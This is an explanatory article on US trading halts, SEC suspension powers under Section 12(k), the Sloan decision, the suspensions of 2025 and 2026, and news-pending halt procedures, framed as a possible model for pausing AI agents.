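# Emergency and discretionary trading halts by regulators and exchange officials, and what they imply for pausing AI agents

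## What a trading halt is and who can order one

A trading halt is a temporary stop to trading in one security or contract that an exchange orders. Some halts start automatically when a price crosses a limit the exchange set in advance. Others, called discretionary halts, start because an official decides that trading must stop. "Discretionary halt" also covers a regulator's suspension of a stock and the closure of a whole market, if a person made the decision.

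Discretionary halts are decades old and automatic halts are comparatively new, according to *Stock market circuit breakers*, a review for the UK government by the finance professor Avanidhar Subrahmanyam. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) adopted its first market-wide automatic halts in October 1988, a year after a crash that took more than 20% off the US market in a day. In a discretionary halt, people use legal authority to stop a fast, largely automated system at short notice. This makes such halts a possible model for authority to pause AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as buying, messaging or running code with little step-by-step human direction.

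### Exchanges, contracts and regulators

An exchange is a marketplace where brokers buy and sell under a common rulebook. A company lists its shares on one exchange, its primary listing exchange, but in the United States the same shares also trade on many others. A halt on one exchange therefore achieves little unless the other venues halt trading too.

Once a buyer and a seller agree on a trade, a clearing house becomes the buyer to each seller and the seller to each buyer (CFTC, *Futures Glossary*). If one side fails to pay, the clearing house bears the loss, so it collects deposits from traders, known as margin, and asks for more when prices move against them. In a crisis, a trader who cannot find the cash to meet such a margin call may have to close the position at once, which pushes the price further in the same direction.

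A short sale is the sale of a borrowed security. If someone borrows a share, sells it at $50 and buys it back at $40, they return the share and keep $10, less the cost of the loan. If the price rises instead, the short seller loses money, and the possible loss has no limit. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. A farmer might use one in June to fix the price of wheat due for delivery in December. Many traders who never intend to handle wheat take the other side or trade the contract among themselves.

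Two federal agencies regulate these markets. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates stocks and other securities, the exchanges and brokers that handle them, and the information that listed companies must publish. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), an independent agency, "oversees futures and options trading", according to Futures Fundamentals. A single event can involve both agencies, because the SEC regulates the shares in a stock index and the CFTC regulates futures contracts on that index.

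Exchanges hold much of the day-to-day authority to halt trading. They are self-regulatory organisations that develop and enforce their own rules under the SEC's supervision. The SEC's *Trading Halts and Delays* states that the exchanges, not the SEC, decide whether to halt a stock.

### Four ways to stop or limit trading

The law treats a trading halt differently from a suspension, though news reports often use the two words interchangeably. Both also differ from closing a market or forbidding one kind of trade.

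| Action | Who orders it | What it covers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading halt | An exchange | One security or contract | Until the exchange reopens trading, often within minutes or hours |
| Trading suspension | A regulator, in the US usually the SEC | Usually one stock, on all US markets | Up to ten business days |
| Market closure | The exchanges or the SEC | All trading on one or more exchanges | From part of a day to several days |
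| Restriction | A regulator or an exchange | One kind of trade, such as short sales | As long as the order states |

The most common reason for a discretionary halt in one stock is that the company is about to publish news likely to move the price. An exchange may also halt a stock when it doubts that the company still meets its listing standards. Both are regulatory halts, which every other US market must honour. The primary listing exchange holds this power because it communicates directly with the company. Nasdaq gave this reason in a rule proposal that appears in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), explaining that listed companies must tell their exchange about certain events and keep lines of communication open with it.

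An operational halt stops trading only on the exchange that calls it, so other markets can carry on. *Trading Halts*, from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), gives the example of a delayed opening, in which the exchange waits for orders to even out after overnight news has left far more buyers than sellers, or the reverse. FINRA, a private body that supervises US brokers, can itself halt stocks that trade over the counter, meaning through dealers and not on an exchange. During a regulatory halt, brokers may neither trade the stock nor publish quotes for it, according to FINRA's *When the Trading Stops*.

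The SEC, not the exchange, decides whether to order a trading suspension. The SEC's *Trading Suspensions* states that the Commission must determine that the public interest and the protection of investors require one. This legal test leaves a great deal to judgment because it specifies no price move or type of event.

Market closures are much rarer. The US stock exchanges closed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the SEC can itself stop all trading on an exchange under Section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the main federal statute on stock trading. A restriction is the lightest of the four in form, since the market stays open and most trades remain legal. In September 2008, for example, the SEC banned short sales of financial companies' shares. It did so through an emergency order, which is temporary and which a regulator may issue without the usual public notice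 and comment. Such orders can also relax rules, sometimes to keep a market open.

### The automatic alternative

A circuit breaker is a rule that stops or limits trading when a preset condition occurs. The CFTC traces this use of the term to the January 1988 report of the presidential task force on the 1987 stock market crash. The United States now has one set of circuit breakers for the whole stock market and another for single stocks.

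The market-wide system halts trading when the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, falls far enough below the previous day's close. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) lists three levels. A fall of 7% (Level 1) or 13% (Level 2) between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m. stops all trading for at least 15 minutes. A fall of 20% (Level 3) at any time ends trading for the day. If the index closed at 5,000 the day before, the triggers are 4,650, 4,350 and 4,000. Levels 1 and 2 can each be triggered only once a day, so after a first halt at 4,650 the index can fall as far as 4,350 before a second. The options exchanges also halt, and they cancel any trades made after the trigger.

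These halts are rare. Schwab's *What Are Stock Market Circuit Breakers?* (2025) lists the most recent as 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Even on a bad day, the market usually falls much less than the first threshold. On 20 November 2026 the S&P 500 fell 3.7%, which the Associated Press' *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026) attributed to AI stocks. That was a little over half the drop required for a Level 1 halt.

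The Limit Up-Limit Down rule covers single stocks. The SEC approved it as a pilot in 2012, after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, and made it permanent in 2019. Computers calculate a band around each stock's average price over the previous five minutes, and no trade may take place outside that band. For stocks above $3, the band is 5% either way for companies in the S&P 500 or the Russell 1000, a broader index of large companies, and 10% for most others. Cheaper stocks have wider bands. In the last 25 minutes of the trading day, the bands double for companies in either index and for stocks under $3.

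If a large company's shares have averaged $25, their price band runs from $23.75 to $26.25. When selling pressure brings the lowest asking price down to $23.75, the stock enters a "limit state", and traders have 15 seconds to buy up or withdraw the offers at that price. If they do not, the primary listing exchange declares a five-minute pause, which it may extend by another five minutes.

Most limit states end without a pause. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) lists 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses in 2025, or about one pause for every nine limit states. There were about 43 pauses on an average trading day, up from 35 in 2024. Single-stock pauses are therefore routine, while a market-wide halt may not happen for years. How much either system calms a market is disputed.

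Some pauses still depend on human judgment. A stock is in a "straddle state" when the best price on one side of the market is outside the band and the best price on the other side is inside it. No timer runs in that case, but the listing exchange may declare a pause if trading looks abnormal.

The newest rules, which cover overnight trading, rely even more on discretion. NYSE Arca, Nasdaq and other exchanges scheduled their first overnight session for 9 p.m. on Sunday 6 December 2026, so that trading would run 23 hours a day, five days a week, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). Overnight trading made up only 0.8% of all trading in the second quarter of 2026, and prices can be erratic when few people trade. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approves a fixed price band for those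 hours, which for most stocks runs from 20% below to 20% above reference prices from the evening before. Trading does not pause automatically when a price reaches the edge of the band. The listing exchange may instead call a halt at its discretion, for example when orders keep arriving outside the band, and the stock then stays halted until the night session ends at 4 a.m. The SEC reasoned that private overnight venues already used similar bands, and that it is better to reopen a halted stock when more buyers and sellers are present. The exchanges consider the arrangement interim and plan to revise it once they have data.

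### The decisions behind a halt

An official who orders a discretionary halt has to settle questions during the event, often within minutes and with poor information, that an automatic trigger mostly settles beforehand. The six questions below are roughly in the order they arise. Each of the cases that follow, from 1979 to 2026, shows officials answering some of them under pressure.

1. *Is there power to act?* An exchange needs a rule that fits the event, and a regulator needs a statute. Nasdaq came to think its own rule too narrow. To halt a stock for "extraordinary market activity", its officials had to believe that the misuse or malfunction of an electronic system was the cause, and the rule's only example was a run of large trades at prices far from the market's. Nasdaq argued, in the filing that the SEC published, that a computer error could spread duplicate orders or bad data while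 prices still looked orderly. It proposed a broader definition. Broader wording catches more emergencies, and it also gives an official's critics less to hold the official to.

2. *Is the case serious enough?* Under the same proposal, Nasdaq's officials would weigh how severe the problem is, how long it is likely to last and whom it could harm. They would consult the other affected markets "if feasible", and would have to conclude in good faith that the facts meet the criteria for a halt. None of these factors has a number attached.

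3. *How wide should the stop be?* The official can stop one stock, one kind of trade, one exchange or everything. A narrow stop spares people who have nothing to do with the problem. It also leaves close substitutes open, and Subrahmanyam warns that traders shut out of one market will take their orders, and the volatility, to another.

4. *How long should it last?* More time allows news to spread and lets traders find the cash for margin calls. It also locks in everyone who needs to sell. Some powers come with a ceiling, such as the SEC's ten business days for a single stock, and an official who nears the ceiling must either reopen or find another legal basis.

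5. *How does trading restart?* The usual method is an auction, in which the exchange gathers orders during the halt and matches them at a single price. After a market-wide halt on the NYSE, a designated market maker, a firm with responsibility for orderly trading in a given stock, runs the auction and can do so by hand if conditions call for it, which may take longer than the 15 minutes. NYSE Arca leaves the job to software. If the auction price would fall outside preset limits, the software widens the limits and tries again five minutes later. After a discretionary halt someone must first decide what counts as safe to reopen: that the news is out, say, or that engineers have fixed the fault. Someone may also have to decide whether trades made just before the stop should stand.

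6. *Who reviews the decision?* The price bands get a routine check. Their operating committee reports to the SEC every year on how often they stopped trading, and for 2025 it saw no need to recalibrate them. With more than ten thousand pauses to count, the committee can look for patterns. A discretionary halt is a single decision, and whoever reviews it, whether a court, a legislature or a regulator, has to judge the official's reasons, which is hard to do unless the official wrote them down at the time.

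## Ordering a halt under Section 12(k) of the Exchange Act

Section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 lets the SEC suspend trading in one security, suspend all trading, and issue emergency orders that temporarily change the rules. Congress widened the emergency-order power in 2004, and OpenJurist's *15 USC 78l* reproduces the amended text.

### The three powers

The SEC can suspend trading in a single security for up to ten business days if it believes the public interest and investor protection require it. It acts "summarily", meaning it need not warn the company or hold a hearing first. It also does not have to show that anyone broke the law, a position the Commission took in a 2020 opinion on Apotheca Biosciences, according to Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *Could the SEC Suspend Alibaba, Baidu, NIO and Other Chinese Military-Linked Stocks?*. The power belongs to the Commission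 as a body, so its chair cannot suspend a stock alone.

The SEC can also suspend all trading, on one exchange or across the market, for up to 90 calendar days. The legal test is the same and does not mention an emergency. The main check is political. The SEC must notify the President, and the suspension takes effect only when the President replies that he or she does not disapprove. If the President does not reply, trading continues unless the exchanges close on their own. The SEC must also consult the Treasury Secretary, the Federal Reserve Board and the CFTC beforehand, unless the emergency makes that impracticable, and must consider their views but does not need their consent.

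An emergency order is more flexible. It lets the SEC alter, suspend or impose requirements on anything that the SEC or an exchange regulates under the securities laws. The SEC first used this power in September 2001, when it relaxed rules so that markets could reopen. In 2008 it used the power to ban short sales of financial shares. An order must help keep markets fair and orderly, ensure that trades clear and settle (so that buyers get their shares and sellers their money), or limit the disruption that the emergency causes.

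An emergency order can last up to ten business days, including extensions. To keep it in force longer, the SEC must find that the emergency still exists and that continuing the order is necessary for one of the purposes above. Even then, the order must end within 30 calendar days. The President can end an emergency order or a market-wide suspension at any time, but has no role when the SEC suspends trading in a single security.

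Section 12(k) defines "emergency" in two ways. The first is a major market disturbance that involves sudden and excessive swings in securities prices generally or substantially disrupts clearing and settlement. The second is any major disturbance that substantially disrupts the securities markets, investment funds, another significant part of the market or the processing of trades. Under either definition, a serious threat of such disruption is enough. Wild trading in one small stock would almost certainly not qualify.

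The second definition dates from 2004 and was a response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The House Committee on Financial Services' *Emergency Securities Response Act of 2003* (2003) explained that transport and communications problems can require emergency relief as much as market disruption can. The committee's bill would have let emergency orders run for 30 business days, and for up to 90 calendar days on a fresh finding. Congress accepted the wider definition but set the limits at ten business days and 30 calendar days.

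When the SEC only wants to relax rules, it can avoid these limits. After September 2001 it used its general power to grant exemptions under Section 36 of the same Act to keep some relief in place beyond ten days. The House committee agreed that this was lawful. The SEC's *Emergency Order*, a list of such orders through 2018, shows Section 12(k) orders in 2001 and 2008, but the SEC granted relief after hurricanes under Section 36 and similar powers. An exemption cannot forbid anyone to trade, so the time limits in Section 12(k) matter most when the SEC wants to stop something.

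### Counting the days

When the SEC counts the business days in a suspension, it includes the day the order takes effect and excludes market holidays. In a 2026 notice, it suspended trading in JM Group, a Hong Kong company, from 15 to 29 January, which is ten business days because markets closed on 19 January for Martin Luther King Jr. Day.

Suppose the SEC issued an order that took effect on Monday 7 December 2026. These are the last days on which it could apply:

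| Type of order | Limit | Last possible day |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension of one security | 10 business days | Friday 18 December 2026 |
| Emergency order, without a fresh finding | 10 business days | Friday 18 December 2026 |
| Emergency order, with a fresh finding | 30 calendar days | Tuesday 5 January 2027 |
| Suspension of all trading | 90 calendar days | Saturday 6 March 2027 |

To continue an emergency order past 18 December, the SEC would have to make its new finding by then. The extension would cover only ten more trading days, because weekends, Christmas and New Year's Day count towards the 30-calendar-day limit.

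### Challenging an order in court

Someone whom an order harms can challenge it in a federal court of appeals. The judges must base their review on the information the SEC had when it issued the order. This protects officials from hindsight, but it also means they cannot defend a hasty order with evidence they found later. (A different statute governs court review of the CFTC's emergency orders.)

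The court cannot put the order on hold unless a panel of judges gives notice, holds a hearing and finds the SEC's action arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. A challenger therefore has to win the main legal argument to get even temporary relief, and a ten-day suspension will usually have ended by then.

A suspended company can also petition the SEC, but the answer may come years later. In June 2026 the SEC refused to end a suspension it had imposed on a penny stock company during the Covid-19 pandemic, according to Law360's *SEC's Peirce Says Trade Suspension Appeals Belong In Court*. Commissioner Hester Peirce agreed with the result but wrote that suspended companies can go to a court of appeals without petitioning the agency first.

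### *SEC v. Sloan*: why the SEC cannot keep renewing a suspension

For decades the SEC applied the ten-day limit to each order, not to the total time a stock could stay suspended, and issued a new order when the old one ran out. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that practice in *SEC v. Sloan* (1978).

The case concerned Canadian Javelin, a company the SEC accused of issuing misleading press releases. The SEC suspended trading in its stock on 29 November 1973 and kept renewing the order until 26 January 1975. Three months later, the SEC suspended trading again because the Royal Canadian Mounted Police were investigating alleged manipulation of the stock. It issued 37 orders in a row, which stopped trading from 29 April 1975 to 2 May 1976.

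Samuel Sloan owned 13 shares and had also bought and shorted the stock in substantial amounts. In his first lawsuit, a court of appeals dismissed most of his claims as frivolous. It did not decide his objection to the back-to-back orders and told him to raise it at a hearing the SEC's lawyers had offered. Sloan asked for the hearing but did not get one, so he sued again in April 1976 and won. The SEC appealed to the Supreme Court, where Sloan argued his own case against Harvey Pitt, who would chair the SEC during the market closure of September 2001.

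No suspension was in force by then, and the SEC argued that there was too little evidence of a live dispute. The Court ruled anyway, because orders this short expire before a court can judge them and Canadian Javelin had been in enough trouble that the SEC might well suspend it again. If the Court had required a suspension to be in force, the SEC could have avoided review by letting each one lapse.

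The SEC argued that it could renew a suspension as long as it decided afresh every ten days that the public interest required it. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for six justices, read the ten-day limit as the maximum for "any single set of circumstances". He called the power to stop trading without notice or a hearing "an awesome power with a potentially devastating impact", and reasoned that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to let the SEC use it indefinitely. Elsewhere, the Act requires notice and a chance to be heard before longer measures. Section 12(j), for example, lets the SEC suspend a security's registration for up to 12 months if it finds that the company broke securities law.

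The Court saw the ten days as time to prepare other remedies, such as a court injunction. The SEC objected that injunctions take time and evidence and work only against wrongdoers. Rehnquist answered that Congress had already weighed the burden on private parties and decided that ten days was enough to gather evidence. If investors needed information, the SEC could publish its reasons when the ten days ended and let them judge for themselves.

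The SEC also pointed out that it had renewed suspensions since 1944, and that a Senate committee had accepted the practice in the 1960s. Rehnquist gave these points little weight because the SEC had never explained in any detail why the statute allowed renewals. He also noted that in 1975 another Senate committee had told the SEC to use Section 12(j) for long cases.

The Court left room for a new suspension based on new facts, such as the discovery of a second scheme. The SEC's lawyer said there had been three separate grounds for suspending trading in Canadian Javelin. The Court replied that even if that were true, 34 of the orders had no new reason behind them.

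The other three justices agreed with the result. William Brennan, joined by Thurgood Marshall, thought the majority had been too gentle with the SEC. He noted that the SEC had kept one stock suspended for 13 years, and that its public notices gave no reason beyond a standard sentence about the public interest. When the agency finally agreed to hear Sloan, it told him to explain under oath why its unstated conclusions were wrong. Brennan called this "obscurantism run riot". He feared that no one could tell whether a new order rested on new facts unless the SEC gave reasons for each suspension.

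Justice Harry Blackmun would have let the SEC renew a suspension occasionally, for instance if it could not warn the public about a suspected manipulation within ten days. He noted a gap in the majority's reasoning, which was that Section 12(j) is of no use if someone other than the company broke the law. That gap became important in 2025, when the SEC began suspending stocks because of unknown outsiders' actions.

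The current text supports the majority's reading, because Congress expressly provided for extending emergency orders, with a required finding and a final deadline, but did not do so for the suspension of a single security.

### The suspensions of 2025 and 2026

On 26 September 2025 the SEC suspended trading in two small companies, QMMM Holding and Smart Digital Group. It had launched a task force on foreign-based companies on 5 September, according to Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *Latest SEC Trading Suspensions Should Be a Wake-Up Call for Foreign Issuers* (2026). QMMM's shares had traded between $1 and $4 for a year after the company went public, then jumped to $207 and dropped to $71 within a week, according to the law firm Cooley's guide *What Foreign Issuers Should Know About SEC Trading Suspensions* (2026).

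The SEC suspected "pump and dump" schemes, in which promoters buy a stock, talk up its price and sell to the people they persuaded. Nasdaq's 2026 rule filing lists 14 suspensions of this kind between 26 September 2025 and 1 February 2026, half of them in the first two weeks.

All 14 companies had their headquarters in Asia, 11 of them in Singapore, Hong Kong or mainland China and the others in Japan, Malaysia and Indonesia. They had gone public in the United States in 2024 or 2025 and raised only $5 million to $15 million each. Thirteen had sold their shares at $4, the exchanges' minimum. With so few shares available, even modest buying could raise the price sharply. Charming Medical's share price, for example, rose from $4 to $29.36 within ten days of its listing.

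Since then, the SEC has suspended trading in at least one more company on the same grounds, bringing the total to at least 15. It suspended Happy City Holdings, based in Hong Kong, from 12 to 26 June 2026. Its notice cited recommendations by "unknown persons via social media", who had also asked investors to send screenshots documenting their trades. TJGC Group may be another case. The SEC suspended it in October 2026 but did not give its reasons in the notice, according to newsroomamerica.com's *SEC Suspends Trading in TJGC Group Limited* (2026).

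These orders give slightly more detail than those Brennan criticised. Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *Happy City Holdings (HCHL) SEC Trading Suspension* (2026) observed that the Happy City order matched the earlier 14 almost word for word. The orders describe the kind of scheme the SEC suspects, but not its evidence about a particular stock. Nasdaq noted in its filing that the 14 earlier orders contained no specific allegations against the companies or anyone associated with them.

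The SEC had previously suspended trading in stocks promoted on social media, including some over-the-counter penny stocks, but the new targets traded on major exchanges. Tejal Shah, a former SEC official, says in Bloomberg Government's *SEC Foreign Firm Suspension Blitz Spurs Monthslong Trading Halts* (2026) that an exchange listing gives a stock "the patina of a real company" and that retail investors are especially vulnerable.

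### The exchange halts that followed

When the SEC's ten-day halts expired, the exchanges kept the stocks halted. Cooley reported that all 14 companies' stocks were still halted on 27 April 2026, seven months after the first SEC orders. Each company had denied taking part in any manipulation and announced that it was cooperating with investigators.

A Nasdaq rule lets the exchange halt a stock when it asks the company for information about whether it still qualifies for listing. The SEC's suspension of Happy City ended on a Friday, and the following Monday Nasdaq announced a halt that would last until the company had "fully satisfied" its request for more information (Nasdaq, 2026). The announcement gave no deadline. Nasdaq does not need an SEC order to use this rule, and it halted TJGC on 15 May, five months before the SEC suspended that stock (Nasdaq, 2026).

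In February 2026 Nasdaq proposed a rule that would let it go further and delist such companies, permanently removing their shares from the exchange. The SEC approved an amended version on 3 June in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Noticing of Filing of Amendment* (2026). Nasdaq may now delist a company that meets every numerical listing standard if trading in its stock suggests manipulation, the SEC has suspended the stock under Section 12(k), and Nasdaq decides that delisting is necessary to protect investors. It can do so even if the apparent manipulators have no known link to the company.

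The rule lists factors for Nasdaq to weigh, including whether enough shares trade freely, whether company news explains the price moves, and whether the company's auditors, banks and lawyers worked on other stocks with suspicious trading. Nasdaq will also consider whether US shareholders could take effective legal action in the company's home country. The list ends with "any other material information", so it guides Nasdaq's judgment without limiting it much.

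SIFMA, a securities industry association, supported the proposal, but most other commenters opposed it. The Small Public Company Coalition wrote that the rule "punishes the victim" and that a short suspension could lead to "effectively indefinite removal" from the exchange. Others warned that a competitor could manipulate a company's stock to get it delisted. Nasdaq replied that it would decide each case individually, and that SEC suspensions are too rare for someone attempting this to predict.

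The SEC sided with Nasdaq. It accepted that if outsiders can easily manipulate a stock, the stock may not have enough shares or investors to support fair trading. It also relied on the appeal process. Nasdaq must give the company written reasons, and the company can put the delisting on hold by appealing to an independent panel. It can then appeal to a review council and finally to the SEC.

### Do the follow-on halts undo the limit in *Sloan*?

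The limit on the SEC's power that the Court interpreted in *Sloan* probably does not legally bind an exchange, which halts stocks under its own rules. The SEC also asks a different question from Nasdaq, because it must decide whether the public interest requires an immediate stop, while Nasdaq decides whether the company still belongs on its market.

For shareholders, though, the result is much the same as it was with Canadian Javelin. They cannot sell on any US exchange, the halt lasts for months because of one set of events, and nobody has offered them a hearing. The SEC also has a role, because it supervises the exchanges and approves their rules. Shah told Bloomberg Government that the timing of the exchange halts suggests coordination behind the scenes. She worked on a similar suspension at the SEC, so her view deserves some weight. But she inferred this from the dates, and she has since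 joined Cooley and co-written its guide for foreign companies. The SEC and Nasdaq declined to comment.

An information request is also a poor way to decide when trading should restart. A company can hand over its accounts and shareholder records, but it may know nothing about strangers who promoted its stock in private chat groups. Pitanium, a Hong Kong cosmetics company, told Bloomberg Government in February that it had provided everything Nasdaq had requested so far, but its stock was still halted in April.

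There is still a good case for some kind of follow-on halt. When an SEC suspension ends, promoters who still hold shares can sell them to new victims. Section 12(j) does not help when the company has done nothing wrong, as Blackmun pointed out, and it is hard to get an injunction against unidentified people. Nasdaq also said in its filing that it may be unable to see private social media groups or trades on other markets, so it may need more than ten days to understand what happened.

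The losses can be large and quick. The U.S. Department of Justice's *US Attorney Announces Recovery* describes Dreamland, another small Nasdaq-listed company with a business in Hong Kong. Its share price rose more than tenfold on 13 and 14 May 2026, at least partly because of social media promotion. The department also reported that the government seized about $10.3 million from ten brokerage accounts in June. Such seizures target suspected manipulators' money and leave other shareholders free to trade, but they require tracing the accounts, which takes time.

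A halt protects people who might otherwise buy at an inflated price, but it does little for those who already own the stock, because the price is likely to collapse when trading resumes, whether after ten days or ten months. When the SEC approved Nasdaq's rule, it cited its 1975 decision that "primary emphasis" belongs on future investors. The *Sloan* majority also cared about current shareholders, and it trusted investors to decide for themselves once they knew the SEC's reasons. That trust is harder to justify when promoters are coaching inexperienced buyers in private messages.

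These arguments justify a longer halt, but not an indefinite one. Nasdaq could have a fixed period to investigate and then either reopen trading or start delisting proceedings. The new rule already provides for written reasons and an appeal, which are much of the protection the Court found in Section 12(j). An information halt offers no comparable process. Even a company that appeals its delisting may stay halted while it waits, because the appeal blocks the delisting but does not necessarily lift a separate information halt.

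Better screening of listings would reduce the need for these halts. In December 2025 the SEC let Nasdaq refuse to list companies whose stocks look easy to manipulate. On 4 December 2026 the SEC announced that Nasdaq would pay $8 million for breaking a listing rule when it reviewed applications from very small companies, as Newsfile (2026) reported.

### What happens after a suspension ends

After an over-the-counter stock has been suspended for more than four business days, a broker generally cannot start quoting prices for it again until it has reviewed current information about the company and gone through a FINRA process. For the first 60 days, other brokers cannot rely on an exception that normally lets them copy existing quotes, and some stocks never regain a normal market.

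Hamilton & Associates calls a suspension "often the 'kiss of death'" for such a stock. The firm explains how a ten-day order can do permanent damage, as brokers withdraw and financing falls through, but it gives no figures on prices or trading volume after suspensions. It also doesn't show how often the damage is permanent, or how much of it comes from the suspension rather than from the problems that led the SEC to act. Apotheca told the SEC that its suspension had worked as a "kill-switch". The SEC declined to cancel the order, reasoning that it had to weigh such harm against the interests of future investors.

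### A request to suspend Chinese companies automatically

Senator Rick Scott and Representative John Moolenaar wrote to SEC Chairman Paul Atkins on 16 July 2026 asking the SEC to use Section 12(k) for national security, according to Hamilton & Associates. They proposed a ten-business-day suspension of stock in any company based in or owned from a "foreign country of concern" whenever the US government adds that company to a security list. They also wanted exchanges to attach a warning to the ticker symbols of listed companies. Their examples included Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker NIO, all far larger than the companies suspended since 2025.

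One of the lists names companies that the Department of War considers Chinese military companies, and had 188 entries after an update in June 2026. Being on the list does not make it illegal for Americans to trade a company's shares. The two lawmakers wanted the suspension to give the SEC time to consider permanent action and to show the market that being on a list has consequences.

The SEC could probably suspend one of these companies for a reason connected with investors, such as confusion about whether brokers could still legally handle the shares. Suspending every company on a list is harder to defend. Section 12(k) requires a suspension to rest on the Commission's own opinion about investors and the public interest, but under this plan another agency's decision would replace that opinion and, in effect, trigger the suspension automatically.

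The plan would also hurt many of the people the power exists to protect. Alibaba and Baidu shares also trade in Hong Kong. If the SEC suspended them in New York, the price could fall in Hong Kong for ten business days while American shareholders waited to sell, and those shareholders would take the whole loss when US trading reopened. When Hamilton & Associates described the request, the SEC had not adopted an automatic suspension policy.

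## Halting one stock while news is pending

An exchange orders a news-pending halt while a company prepares an announcement. These halts are routine and usually much shorter than SEC suspensions, which are rare and last for days. The NYSE's manual for listed companies describes the aim as "a period of calm for public evaluation" of the news.

Suppose an investor has left a standing order to sell a stock at $20.10, and the company announces that it has accepted a takeover offer of $30 a share. If trading continues, whoever reads the announcement fastest can buy the investor's shares at $20.10. A halt gives the investor time to cancel the order.

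### From the company's call to the first trade

During the day, a Nasdaq company must notify the exchange's MarketWatch department at least ten minutes before it releases material news, according to the National Law Review. The company submits this notice on an electronic form (Aigbe, *NASDAQ Issues New FAQ On MarketWatch News Submittals*, 2024). The NYSE also requires ten minutes' notice. News is material if it would reasonably be expected to affect the share price or influence investors' decisions.

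Exchange staff then decide whether the news justifies a halt. They read the company's notice, watch the newswires and the trading, and talk to the company (Marshall, Rogers and Zechman, *Why can't I trade?*, 2017). Staff can also act without a notice, for example by calling the company when a rumour is moving the price. The rules don't set a minimum price move or list events that require a halt. In the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 to Proposed Rule Change* (2022), Nasdaq argued that exact standards would force it to halt some stocks when other facts weighed against a halt, and prevent it from halting others that needed one.

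When staff order a halt, they attach a code for the reason. On Nasdaq, T1 means news is pending. T2 means the company has begun to release the news but the halt continues while it spreads. T12 means the exchange has asked the company for information, and can stay in place for months, as it did after the SEC suspensions of 2025 and 2026. Staff use T3 to announce when quoting and trading will resume.

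The halt reaches other venues through the securities information processor, a system that combines quotes and trades from every exchange into one public feed. Many trading firms' computers read the halt message and stop trading the stock automatically. Nasdaq also posts halts on its website, but noted in its 2022 filing that few firms had relied on such alternatives. If the feed fails, some trades may therefore go through after the halt begins.

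Nasdaq proposed to deal with such trades by having a halt officially start when the listing exchange declares it, even if the message arrives late. Exchanges could then use the same cut-off when deciding which trades to cancel. The listing exchange could backdate a halt only in exigent circumstances. Nasdaq gave the example of an exchange that lifted a halt by mistake, then reimposed it from the moment of the error. The SEC approved the new rule in June 2022, but a Nasdaq filing from summer 2026 still calls it a "future" rule.

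This timetable shows how a halt might work for a Nasdaq company whose shares trade at $20. The events are invented, but the order of the steps and the minimum notice follow Nasdaq's rules.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:00 | The company tells MarketWatch that at 11:15 it will announce a $30 cash takeover |
| 11:05 | Staff judge the news material and halt the stock with code T1; other venues stop trading it |
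| 11:15 | The company publishes the announcement, and the code changes to T2 |
| 11:30 | Staff conclude that the news has spread, and post the times for quoting and trading |
| 11:35 | Traders can enter quotes and orders, but no trades take place |
| 11:40 | An auction produces the first trade |

The five minutes before the auction are the "display only" period. Traders can see how the price is forming and adjust their orders. Nasdaq's software then chooses the price at which the most shares can change hands, in an auction called the Halt Cross. Suppose these orders have arrived by 11:40:

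| Price | Shares buyers want at this price | Shares sellers offer at this price | Shares that can trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $29.00 | 90,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| $29.20 | 90,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| $29.40 | 50,000 | 45,000 | 45,000 |
| $29.60 | 30,000 | 95,000 | 30,000 |

The stock reopens at $29.40, and all 45,000 shares trade at that price, including those of sellers who would have accepted $29.00. The price stays below $30 because the takeover could still fall through. On the NYSE, a designated market maker runs the reopening auction, as it does after a market-wide halt.

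Restarting trading can take much longer than fixing the problem that caused a halt. In August 2013 Nasdaq halted all the stocks it listed because the public data feed for them had failed. The feed was working again within 17 minutes, but trading stayed halted for three hours because firms asked for time to clear old orders and reconnect. When the NYSE lost a similar feed in October 2014, it kept trading and switched to a backup within 30 minutes. Firms had no order books to rebuild, and Nasdaq concluded that the NYSE's approach had caused less disruption. Partly because of this experience, the exchanges decided not to require a halt whenever a data failure lasted longer than a fixed time.

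### Who decides before the market opens

Nasdaq trades from 4 a.m., and its staff can halt a stock before the main session opens at 9:30 much as they would later in the day. The NYSE does not start trading until 9:30, but other venues trade NYSE-listed stocks earlier and must obey an NYSE halt.

Before the market opens, the NYSE largely lets the company decide whether to halt its stock. Since September 2015, listed companies have had to notify the exchange of material news from 7 a.m., and the exchange can halt a stock before the open if the company requests it. If a company announces poor results at 8 a.m. without requesting a halt, its shares may fall on other exchanges before the NYSE opens. This arrangement draws on the company's knowledge of its own news, but the managers' interests may differ from those of the investors trading at that hour.

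### Do these halts calm trading?

When exchange staff halt a stock, its price is usually about to move anyway. If the price swings wildly after trading resumes, the news, rather than the halt, may be the cause. Comparing halted stocks with ordinary stocks on an ordinary day would therefore make halts look harmful even if they helped.

*Volume, Volatility, and New York Stock Exchange Trading Halts* (1994), by Charles Lee, Mark Ready and Paul Seguin, compared NYSE halts with "pseudohalts", periods without a halt that matched the real ones in time of day, length and the size of the price change relative to the market. On the first full trading day after a real halt, volume was 230% higher than after a pseudohalt, and volatility was 50% to 115% higher, depending on the measure. The extra volatility faded within hours, but the extra volume lasted into the third day. Media coverage explained only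 part of the difference.

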